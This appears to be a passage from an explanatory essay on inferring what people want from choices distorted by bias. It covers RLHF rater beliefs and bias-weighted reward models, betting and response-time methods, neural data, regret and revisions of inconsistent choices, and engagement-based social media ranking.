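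A rater's choice may also depend on beliefs about the system. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car stays on it and −1 if it falls, and the safe road is worth 0. With a chance p of falling, the cliff road is worth 1 − 2p on average, so a rater should prefer it only if they think p is below one half. Two raters who want the same thing will disagree if one thinks p is below one half and the other thinks it is above, so it would be a mistake to infer that the second rater prefers longer drives.

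Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge an action by what the system will be able to do after training rather than by what a perfect system would do. They tested this on a small grid with cliffs, where they set the rewards and simulated the raters. When the trained system made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 with raters who correctly assumed this and 1.71 with raters who expected 30 percent of moves to be random. When half of the moves were random, the return was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who expected none. But with 10 percent random moves, the return was higher with raters who expected a perfect system (3.11) than with raters who had the right figure (1.47).

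Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which real people compared 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Participants who had first seen a video of the car crashing chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen it drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from a third that saw no video beforehand. The analysis covered 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The experiment shows that beliefs can change comparisons, but not which comparisons were right, because the participants' true preferences were unknown. The researchers suggest showing raters how the system really behaves before asking them to compare, which would make the raters' beliefs more accurate and leave less to correct afterwards.

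### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct the comparisons after people have made them. The standard reward model applies the same β, the number that sets how closely choices follow the scores, to every comparison. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. They ask a separate language model, the judge, how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. If D is that probability, then in their larger experiment

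β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

A comparison with D at 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D at 0.5 gets 0.05. A low β gives a comparison little influence on the scores, but it can't turn a choice into evidence for the opposite answer, so the method needs at least some raters to choose well.

The researchers used questions designed to provoke biases. A well-known one describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. For each question, the researchers simulated three comparisons that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer, rather than using raters.

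The larger of their two sets has about 29,000 such questions covering 29 biases. They held back 2,900 for testing and used others to train a small language model, Mistral 7B. Before training, it answered 42 percent of the test questions correctly. Training with the same β for every comparison reduced this to about 2 percent. The reward model had learned the majority's answer to each question, so a mistake that people made in three-quarters of the comparisons appeared almost every time after training, much as with the umpires' shared errors. Changing the fixed β made no difference, because it only rescales the scores.

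With a separate β for each comparison, the model answered 68 percent correctly, because one correct comparison can outweigh several biased ones. If D is 0.5 for the biased choices and 0.3 for the correct one, three biased comparisons have a combined weight of 0.14, while the single correct one has a weight of 0.95. Even with five biased comparisons for each correct one, the model answered 54 percent correctly.

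The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but made almost no difference for the four it recognised less than 55 percent of the time. The method also did better than a fixed β in a smaller experiment with 205 questions and a stronger judge, but only 21 of the questions were used for testing, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

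### Where the judge's idea of a bias comes from

Horter and colleagues use an answer key as the ground truth. For the smaller set of questions, the key lists correct answers. For the larger set, they use the option that scored as least biased on the set's own measure of bias, so success on that set means agreeing with the people who wrote the measure about what a bias is.

Horter and colleagues expect that the text used to train language models contains enough information for the judge to recognise a bias. If so, the judge applies a normative assumption that it learned from human writing. This resembles Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which an algorithm needs only a few labelled examples. The training text was not quite enough by itself, because the judge for the larger set systematically picked the sound answer as the biased one for some biases. The researchers used 20 labelled examples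 of each bias to find these cases, then reversed the judge's scores for them. A few labels thus solved a small version of the problem of reversed signs.

Human advisers also learn from other people what counts as a mistake, so an assumption isn't suspect just because it was learned from text. The assumption is quite safe in the Linda problem, because the laws of probability settle the answer. Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model overrule people's stated choices risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown people to choose less rationally. That is a fair defence of their test questions. It is weaker for two other examples they give of distorted preferences, a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains and a preference for immediate rewards, because researchers still disagree about when these are mistakes.

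The lunch example shows how much the advice could depend on the judge's opinion. At the counter, the diner ordered 30 salads and 70 burgers. Suppose the judge sees no sign of bias in the salads, so each has a weight of about 1. If it gives each burger a 35 percent chance of reflecting a bias, the burgers have a combined weight of 57 and still outweigh the salads. At 45 percent, their weight falls to 13, and the advice at the counter changes to salad. If the judge instead gave each advance order of salad a 50 percent chance of reflecting a bias (D = 0.5), the combined weight of those 80 salads would fall to 4. The 20 burgers ordered in advance would then outweigh them, and the advice would be to have a burger every day.

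A more capable judge would know more of the arguments on both sides, but D would still reduce them to one number. We also couldn't check that number as Horter and colleagues did, because labeling 20 of the diner's burgers as mistakes or sound choices would require already knowing what the diner wants.

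## Using beliefs, response times and brain measurements

The record of the 200 lunches contains only the orders. An adviser could also find out what the diner expected to eat, how long they hesitated, and what happened in their brain while they chose. Two explanations that fit the same orders may predict different expectations, response times or brain activity, and measuring these can then rule one of them out.

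### Bets that reveal a false belief

Beliefs are a good place to start because we can sometimes check them against the facts. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use bets to find out what people believe. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times and can choose between two bets on the next flip:

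| | Heads | Tails | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $120 | $90 | $105 |
| Bet on tails | $85 | $120 | $102.50 |

The person bets on tails. After three tails, they likewise accept a lower average payment to bet on heads. When they have seen no flips, they take whichever bet pays more.

The person seems to believe that tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Caution can't explain the bet on tails, because each bet gives an even chance of $120 and the bet on heads pays $5 more if it loses. Anyone who wants more money should bet on heads, whatever their attitude to risk, unless they think tails is more likely.

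Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, also show how to measure such a belief. The person names a number q between 0 and 1, and the experimenter then draws a price r at random. If r is below q, the person wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails. Otherwise, they win $1 with probability r if it lands heads. Someone who thinks that tails has probability p should want the bet on tails when

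p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r

which simplifies to p > r. They therefore do best by naming q = p. Suppose they name 0.55 after six heads and the price is 0.52. They bet on tails and have a 24 percent chance of winning, when the bet on heads would have given them 26 percent.

Once we know about the false belief, we can allow for it when interpreting the person's other choices. Suppose that after six heads the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails they ask for the reverse. Both times, they ask for blueberries on the result they think is more likely, so they must like blueberries better. An adviser can then recommend blueberries outright.

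A bet is itself a choice, so Christiano's lookup table contains every bet a person would make, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. We can infer the person's beliefs from bets only by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to them whichever way the coin lands, which Kőszegi and Rabin call a "painfully reasonable" assumption. Without it, we could say that the person enjoys betting on a change of luck. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a model including this taste would reproduce all the bets, but they reject it because the taste is strange and has to be made up after the fact, while the gambler's fallacy helps to explain behaviour in other settings. The assumption about the dollar is still normative, but few people would dispute it.

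The assumption is less safe when the person already has something at stake. An investor whose savings are in shares will be poorer after a crash, so an extra dollar may then be worth more to them. If it is worth 1.5 times as much, an investor who thinks the chance of a crash is 50 percent will name 0.6 in the procedure above, and we would wrongly conclude that they were too pessimistic.

People can also reason well and still hold a false belief. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* that people who update their beliefs correctly can commit the fallacy too. How the person came to the false belief matters for judging their rationality, but an adviser only needs to know that the coin is fair and the person thinks otherwise.

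### Bets on one's own behaviour

The same method can test whether people know what they will do. A day ahead, the canteen could ask the diner to name a dish and promise them a few cents only if they order it at the counter. If the payment is too small to affect the order, the diner should name the dish they expect to choose. A diner who names salad and then usually orders a burger seems to have misjudged what they would do.

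However, Kőszegi and Rabin warn that this inference can fail when the later choice is partly random, as the diner's is. Someone who watches television instead of exercising three times out of four might still sensibly put the money on exercise, because doing so gives them another reason to exercise.

The bet would be more informative if it depended on how hungry the diner was when they made it. Suppose that, for the same lunch the next day, they bet on a burger before a large dinner and on salad after it. A wish to control themselves would not explain this, because their hunger tonight gives them no reason to want a different lunch tomorrow. They are probably underestimating how much their tastes will change with their hunger, which psychologists call projection bias. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues (2002) in which long-term heroin users put a price on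 a future dose of a heroin substitute. Users whose cravings were satisfied at the time offered less than those who were deprived, although everyone was choosing for the same familiar situation.

An adviser may not know which choice to trust even when someone has clearly mispredicted their own behaviour. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic and would commit to that now, but she asks for anaesthetic during labour. The later choice is better for her if she underestimated the pain, but the earlier one is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still endorses.

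Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for states in which people are unlikely to be mistaken. A hungry person presumably knows what food is worth on an empty stomach, which would favour the diner's orders at the counter. But Kőszegi and Rabin add that people may judge impulsive consumption better when they don't feel the impulse, which would favour the advance orders. So the bets can show that the diner mispredicts their lunch, but the adviser still needs an assumption about when the diner's judgement is sound.

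### Response times and the strength of a preference

Response times help with a different problem: we don't know how random error is distributed. The logit rule assumes that error is symmetric, meaning that it favours each option equally often and by the same amounts. Suppose a diner finds salad better by 1 on six days in ten and the burger better by 3 on the other four. They choose salad 60 percent of the time, so the logit rule gives salad the higher value. But the burger is better on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

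The 2018 version of *Time Will Tell*, by the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, shows how this can happen with money. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. Their utility for an amount m is m^α, where α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. They take the sure payment 60 percent of the time, even though the gamble has a higher average utility (1.05 versus 1).

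*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to infer preferences without assuming how errors are distributed. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Psychologists have found this in many laboratory tasks, including deciding which of two numbers is larger. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory that journal editors take longer over borderline papers.

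Let p(x) be the share of choices that go to x, and let Fx(t) be the share of those choices that the person makes within time t. Then x has at least as high an average utility as y if

p(x) × Fx(t) ≥ p(y) × Fy(t) for every time t

In other words, x must be level or ahead in the count of choices at every moment, as well as at the end. Two invented diners, who each order 60 salads and 40 burgers, show the difference:

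| Time limit | Ana's salads | Ana's burgers | Ben's salads | Ben's burgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 seconds | 50 | 30 | 45 | 37 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If salad is also ahead at all the times between these, Ana's orders reveal a preference for salad. Ben's orders don't reveal a preference either way, because his quick orders for burgers could come from a few very strong preferences for a burger, which might outweigh many mild preferences for salad.

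To see why the condition works, note that the salads Ana orders within a given time are the ones where salad was better by at least some amount z. The condition therefore means that salad is better by more than z at least as often as the burger is, for every z. The average difference in utility is

∫ P(salad better by more than z) dz − ∫ P(burger better by more than z) dz

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The first is at least as large as the second, so the average can't favour the burger.

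This result assumes that a stronger preference always produces a faster choice, that this relationship is the same for both dishes, and that the average preference is what matters. The last assumption is partly a value judgment, because it allows a few intense cravings to outweigh many mild preferences.

### How well response times predict choices

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that, in data from 31 people choosing among 17 snacks, slightly more than 60 percent of the choices met the condition.

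If we do assume that error is symmetric, response times can also predict choices between options that a person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses pretzels over a reference snack 80 times in 100, and crisps over the same snack 90 times in 100. The logit rule predicts that they prefer crisps. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues would instead compare the response times of the 50th fastest choice of each snack, the time by which the person has chosen it in half of all trials. If this is 1.2 seconds for pretzels and 1.5 seconds for crisps, the typical advantage over the reference snack is larger for pretzels, so they would predict that the person chooses pretzels over crisps.

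In the snack data, this method predicted about 80 percent of new choices correctly, compared with about 74 percent for a logit model. The 80 percent includes easy cases, in which a person preferred one snack to the reference and the reference to the other. When the prediction depended on response times alone, it was correct about 65 percent of the time.

*Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) found a larger advantage for gambles. The method predicted 76 and 72 percent of new choices in two datasets, compared with 60 and 59 percent for the best standard models. The standard models were a weak comparison, since a coin toss would get about 50 percent right. The advantage disappeared when the researchers predicted how often people would choose each gamble, which requires a stronger assumption about error. In one dataset, a standard model was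 off by an average of 14 percentage points and the response-time method by 21. The method also requires people to make the same choices many times, which is harder to arrange for career decisions than for choices between snacks.

Economists have since used the condition to test whether odd patterns of choice are just random error. Benkert and colleagues describe a 2024 study which concluded that choosing gambles 1 and 4 from Savage's list reflects real preferences. Another 2024 study found the same for a sizeable fraction of cyclic choices, in which people choose a over b, b over c and c over a. These results make it harder to dismiss such choices as random error, but acting on a real preference can still be a mistake.

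### When slowness has another cause

People may also choose slowly because an option is unfamiliar. A diner who has never had the soup might take a while to choose it over the reference dish, even if they would like it a lot, and we would then rank it too low. Benkert and colleagues deal with this by requiring a larger gap in response times before inferring a preference. In the snack data, predictions became more accurate as the gap grew, approaching 100 percent for the largest gaps. This suggests that the link between speed and preference varies between pairs of snacks, and that a large enough gap usually compensates for this variation.

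Some people are also slower in general. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each person's response times by the time they take to answer a simple question, such as how old they are.

Conflict is a harder problem. Suppose Ana has to resist the smell of the grill whenever she chooses salad, and that this adds two seconds to every salad order. By the two-second mark, she has ordered 15 burgers and no salads, so the condition fails even though she values the dishes exactly as before. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that impulses make response times harder to interpret. A quick burger order may show a strong preference, a strong impulse or just a habit, and we can't tell these apart without knowing which influences count as biases.

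Benkert and colleagues use response times to remove the bias caused by a frame. They consider two frames that push people in opposite directions and assume that both push an indifferent person equally hard, so that person should follow either frame equally quickly. Suppose 100 people order a day ahead, which favors salad, and another 100 order at the counter, which favors burgers. Within three seconds, 55 of the first group have chosen salad and 45 of the second group have chosen a burger. Because these numbers add up to 100, three seconds is how long an indifferent person takes, and 55 percent of people truly prefer salad.

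One test of this method used an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a Covid vaccine. The share who declined was 34.2 percent when the default was no appointment and 30.3 percent when the default was an appointment. From these two groups, the method predicted that 33.8 percent would decline with no default, while Goldin and Reck's calculation from consistent choosers gave 31.5 percent. The actual share was 33.5 percent, with a standard error of about 3 points because each group had only roughly 200 people. Both predictions were within that margin, so the experiment is weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

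The assumption of equal pushes is also the point in dispute at the canteen. In model A only the counter distorts the diner's choices, and in model B only the public list does. If we assume that the two frames distort them equally, we put the true log-odds for salad midway between 1.386 and −0.847, at about 0.27. We would then mildly recommend salad, but only because we assumed equal distortion.

### What brain signals can add

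*When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* (Zhu, 2025) argues that brain measurements alone can't show how much a person values something, so they don't avoid these disputes. To draw a conclusion about welfare from a brain signal, we need a computational model of what the signal represents, and then a welfare standard for judging whether that quantity matters.

Dopamine shows why the model is necessary. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal a prediction error, the difference between the reward a person gets or now expects and what they expected before. In a simulation by Zhu, a cue comes shortly before a reward worth 1. On the first trial, the prediction error is 1 when the reward arrives. After 300 trials, it is 0.82 at the cue and 0 at the reward, because the cue has made the reward predictable. The reward is still worth 1, but anyone who took the signal as a measure of pleasure would wrongly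 conclude that the reward had become worthless.

With a good model, brain signals can sometimes separate explanations that choices can't. The probability of a person's choices and brain signals together is

P(choices, signals | model) = P(choices | model) × P(signals | choices, model)

When two models predict the same choices, only the last term in the equation can distinguish them. Zhu proves that it does so if the models predict different patterns of signals and researchers fix in advance how signals may relate to the quantities in the models. Otherwise, researchers could adjust that relationship until either model fitted. The equation doesn't include the welfare standard, because an outside judgment about which choices are good for someone doesn't cause their choices or brain activity. More data therefore can't determine which standard to use.

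A revised version of the paper tests these ideas on smoking. Under a theory Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, people who take up smoking are following a consistent plan that takes addiction into account. Under another theory, cues such as the sight of a cigarette trigger choices that go against the person's long-term interests. Both theories can explain who starts smoking and how smokers respond when they expect prices to rise. Zhu cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Jeffrey Engelmann and colleagues, *Neural substrates of smoking cue reactivity*, as evidence that smoking cues reliably activate regions of smokers' brains including the ventral striatum, which is involved in processing rewards.

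This finding does little to show which theory is right. As Zhu points out, the evidence comes from people looking at cues and doesn't measure value or prediction error while they decide whether to buy cigarettes. A smoker following a consistent plan would probably also respond to a picture of something they like. To test the theories against each other, researchers would need to record signals during real decisions for which the theories predict different signals.

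Even then, the signals would not determine what governments should do. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts sales according to the buyer's date of birth. When the government assessed the law, it counted years of healthy life, valued at £70,000 each, and used no brain measurements. Someone who thinks the pleasure of smoking should count for more could accept the evidence from every brain scan and still object to the law.

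Zhu's conclusion needs qualifying for an adviser who has already decided to defer to the smoker's own long-term goals or moment-to-moment feelings. A well-validated brain signal could be evidence about those goals or feelings, but the decision to defer to them would still need a separate argument.

At the canteen, a valid measure of value could help to distinguish model A from model B. When the canteen hides the list, the value of ordering salad in advance should fall in model B but stay the same in model A. If the evidence favoured model A, we would still have to decide whether giving less weight to the future is a bias. Response times don't settle that question either. They replace an assumption about the shape of random error with one about speed, but they don't show whether a craving should count. Bets need the least controversial assumption, that money is worth the same either way, but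 they can only reveal false beliefs, and a diner who correctly predicts choosing the burger and knows how it will make them feel has none.

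## Asking people which choices they stand by

A diner with no false beliefs about lunch may still wish they had ordered the salad instead of the burger, and an adviser can ask them whether they do. Giving their answer more weight than what they ordered is a normative assumption, but many people would accept it. The answer also comes from a real person rather than a hypothetical one like Railton's ideal adviser.

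### Regret

Armstrong, who co-proved the theorem about planners, suggests treating regret as evidence of what people want in his post *Normative assumptions: regret*. In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Treated as mere behaviour, these remarks fit a preference for either gift, but if we assume that expressions of regret reflect what people want, we can conclude that this person prefers the sword.

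The person could still be perverse. They might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail completely at lying. Armstrong would watch what they do when they can influence which gift they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are glad to have it, we could still claim that they pursue gifts sensibly and speak perversely, but that requires a more complicated planner. Simplicity alone could not rule out reversed preferences, but it starts to help once we trust regret.

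Regret is not always reliable. Someone who has just received the iPhone from a beloved but formal relative will probably say they are delighted, whether or not they are. Armstrong accepts that the reliability of regret depends on context in complicated ways, and that a long list of exceptions would remove much of the benefit of simplicity. A comment on the post adds that if someone regrets every choice, their regret is no evidence of what they want.

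Knowing how a choice turned out can also distort people's judgment of it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and their risks to participants, who rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly. People probably judge their own decisions similarly, so a patient may regret a sensible operation because it failed. Counting only regrets about the decision itself, such as "I knew it was wrong when I did it", may not solve this, because people who know how things turned out also tend to overestimate how much they knew beforehand.

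The order of the questions may matter too. The diner may regret the burgers if we first ask about their weight, but regret the salads if we first ask how much they enjoy their lunch breaks.

### Shared judgments about what is irrelevant

In a second post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong looks for evidence in judgments of irrationality that most people share. He compares three ways of changing what someone will pay for the same product: having them hear an arbitrary number, having the seller insult or compliment them, and having the seller do so while the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first effect a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between.

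He concludes that whether we call behaviour irrational mostly depends on our view of what shouldn't matter to a choice. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because we accept that appetite changes during the day. We dismiss the arbitrary number because it has nothing to do with the emotions and aims that people use to explain their lives.

This describes quite well how people judge each other, but it is less useful when they disagree. Some people would compare the diner's change of mind at the counter to wanting curry at lunch, and others would compare it to the arbitrary number. Armstrong grants that different people and cultures would resolve such cases differently. He also points out that having people label which statements are honest or unbiased doesn't solve the problem, because the labels are human statements too. Someone who sincerely says "I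 am not racist" may be wrong, and so may the person who labels that statement as true.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Researchers can show people a conflict between their choices and a principle and ask what they want to do about it, instead of waiting for regret. Savage did this to himself after noticing that he had chosen gambles 1 and 4, and decided that his choices, not the principle, were wrong. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) defend his reasoning as a way to correct one's own choices, but argue that it doesn't show that behavioural scientists can identify errors in other people's.

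In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They asked people to choose between gambles like his, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that 17 of the 29 participants made the choices Savage had rejected. The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical.

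Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used real money and asked people about the principles before showing them any conflict with their choices. The 110 participants, mostly students, first saw general rules about lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they could either let the experimenters apply it to a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many designed to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

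Six of the rules were standard principles of decision theory, and six were their opposites, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". The last three columns of the table show what people did when their choices violated a principle they had endorsed.

| Principle | Endorsed it | Endorsed its opposite | Changed choices | Dropped principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
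| If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If you choose A over B, still do so when both are mixed with the same lottery | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Ignore any part that two lotteries share, even if that part changes | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
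| If you choose A over B once, choose A again | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

The remaining few percent made other changes. Choosing Savage's gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3 conflicts with the fifth principle, because the two pairs differ only in a shared 89 percent chance, which pays $0.5 million in gambles 1 and 2 and nothing in gambles 3 and 4.

Endorsing a principle did not help people follow it. Those who had endorsed one violated it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their choices in 47 percent, dropped the principle in 13 percent and left the inconsistency in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices people changed as mistakes by their own standards. They suspect that tiredness explains some of the unresolved conflicts, since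 people left somewhat more unresolved towards the end.

### Whether people were just agreeing

Participants might have endorsed the principles because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. The opposite rules are a good check on this, because the experimenters presented them in the same way and few people endorsed them. Participants also had no default when choosing what to revise, and they compared their choices with a rule they had picked themselves, not with an expert's advice.

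Nielsen and Rehbeck's evidence on revisions is weaker, because people who had endorsed an opposite rule also changed their choices to fit it in 20 percent of conflicts. An online follow-up with 500 people tested only the fourth principle, which economists call independence, and its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with the rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices 31 percent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. So at least some people seem to defer to any rule they are shown.

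Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data. They objected that the overall figures gave extra weight to people with many violations and to principles tested in more lotteries. The second principle alone accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. After correcting for this weighting, they found that people revising their choices favoured the principle over its opposite for only two of the six principles, the first and the third.

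They then tested the first principle on 451 new participants online. People who had both endorsed and violated it corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. This confirms the effect, though it is much smaller than in the laboratory. Seventy-eight percent of participants endorsed the principle, but 51 percent endorsed its opposite. It is hard to see why half would want such a rule to choose for them, unless many misunderstood it or agreed with whatever they saw.

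Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people did not favour some of the principles. People may reject independence, as Slovic and Tversky's results suggest and two larger recent experiments confirm. Or they may want to follow independence but not see how their choices conflict with it, because the principle involves complicated mixtures of lotteries. An adviser should leave the choices alone in the first case and explain the conflict better in the second. The sample was also too small to show much about some of the other principles. For example, only 5 percent of the original participants had endorsed the opposite of the sixth principle.

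Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave their online participants puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 36 percent of the time and dropped the principle 17 percent of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27 percent of the time and dropped the principle 30 percent of the time. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that people who think harder are more likely to side with the principle.

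These results are a reason to discuss the inconsistencies with the patient facing surgery, as Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer, instead of correcting the patient's answer without asking. Some people would approve of the correction, but others would keep their original choice after hearing the argument for it.

It may be possible to do this without mentioning a principle. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked people about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them which of their answers were inconsistent and let them reconsider. An adviser could likewise show the diner how the orders they place a day ahead differ from those they place at the counter, and ask whether they would change any of them. The diner could reply that both sets are fine.

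### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have a lot of data on users' behaviour, and they rank posts mostly by predicting what users will click on, like or share. Researchers have compared these rankings with what users say they want.

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport and colleagues studied two Facebook algorithms, one that ranks posts from a user's existing friends in the News Feed and one that suggests new friends. Kleinberg and colleagues report that in the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts. When asked, users said they valued posts from both groups about equally.

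The researchers did not find the same pattern in friend suggestions. Their explanation is that people scroll through posts almost automatically, which gives unconscious bias more influence, but think before adding a friend. Time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in people's choices in a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommendation system.

Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues made a similar comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, they collected posts from the feeds of about 800 users. Some were the posts Twitter's algorithm had ranked highest for each user, and the others were the most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then described the emotions in each post and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

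Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of the most recent political posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political posts less than the most recent ones. So engagement gave some indication of what users said they wanted, but it was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

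The researchers also ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have given users more posts they already agreed with. A user who asks for fewer angry posts may not realise they will also see fewer posts from the other side.

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

A company that cared only about its users could still harm them by maximising engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show how in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which presents a mathematical version of the smart pantry problem. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive side can keep the user scrolling after the posts have stopped being worthwhile.

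In a simplified version, reading a post takes time worth 1, and a worthwhile post has a value of 3, for a net benefit of 2. Each visit offers ten worthwhile posts on average, followed by worthless ones. After each post, there is a probability p that the user scrolls on without thinking. If they do stop to think, they continue only if the posts are still worthwhile. They therefore read an average of p/(1 − p) worthless posts, and their net benefit is

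10 × 2 − p/(1 − p)

| p | Worthless posts | Total posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 24 | 34 | −4 |

As the company makes its posts harder to resist, engagement rises and the benefit falls. In the last row, the user would be better off not opening the app. If they realise this, they will delete it, and engagement will suddenly fall to zero. In the original model, users also quit abruptly after a period of rising engagement.

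But higher engagement can also be good for users. If the company kept p at 0.5 and offered 28 worthwhile posts instead of ten, users would again read 29 posts, and their net benefit would be 55. The company can't tell from the number of posts read whether it has created a benefit of 55 or 1, so it needs other evidence.

### Correcting a large dataset with a small survey

Companies can get some of that evidence by asking users. They can't ask about every post, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that they can survey a small sample, learn how behaviour relates to what people say they want, and apply that relationship to everyone.

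Suppose a company shows users two kinds of posts, arguments and hobby posts. Users click on 30 percent of the arguments they see and 20 percent of the hobby posts, so ranking by clicks puts arguments first. The company then shows some users a sample of posts and asks whether they want more like them.

| | Clicked on | Wanted, if clicked on | Wanted, if not clicked on | Wanted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
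| Arguments | 30% | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Hobby posts | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

For arguments, the last column is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. The corrected ranking puts hobby posts first. The company can now use a post's type and the predicted chance that a user will click on it to estimate how much any user wants the post, without asking them.

This works only if the survey gets enough answers for each group of users and posts that the company wants to treat differently. With 400 answers, an estimate of 40 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to separate the two kinds of posts, but a company with 1,000 groups would need 400,000 answers for the same precision in each. The people who answer must also resemble those who don't, which is doubtful if heavy users skip surveys to keep scrolling.

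The company must also record any information the correction depends on. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that nobody can correct the News Feed's bias across all users without knowing the race or religion of the friend who posted. Many people would object to a company collecting that information, even for this purpose.

Finally, the relationship between clicks and wishes has to stay the same. If the company starts to promote hobby posts, their authors may write more provocative headlines to get clicks. The survey would then no longer show how clicks relate to wishes, and the company would have to repeat it.

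Companies can also compare different kinds of behaviour. Clicking is fairly automatic, while writing a comment usually takes more thought, so a large gap between the two may show where clicks are misleading. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the more deliberate behaviour is still somewhat biased. Estimating what people would do with no automatic behaviour requires extrapolating beyond the data, using a mathematical model of how the bias shrinks as people think more.

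An imperfect correction can still be useful. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eyes, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for it, although they still have little other information about what a searcher is thinking.

For advice to one person, the correction is mainly a substitute for asking, since that person may not want what similar people want.

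### Biases in the answers

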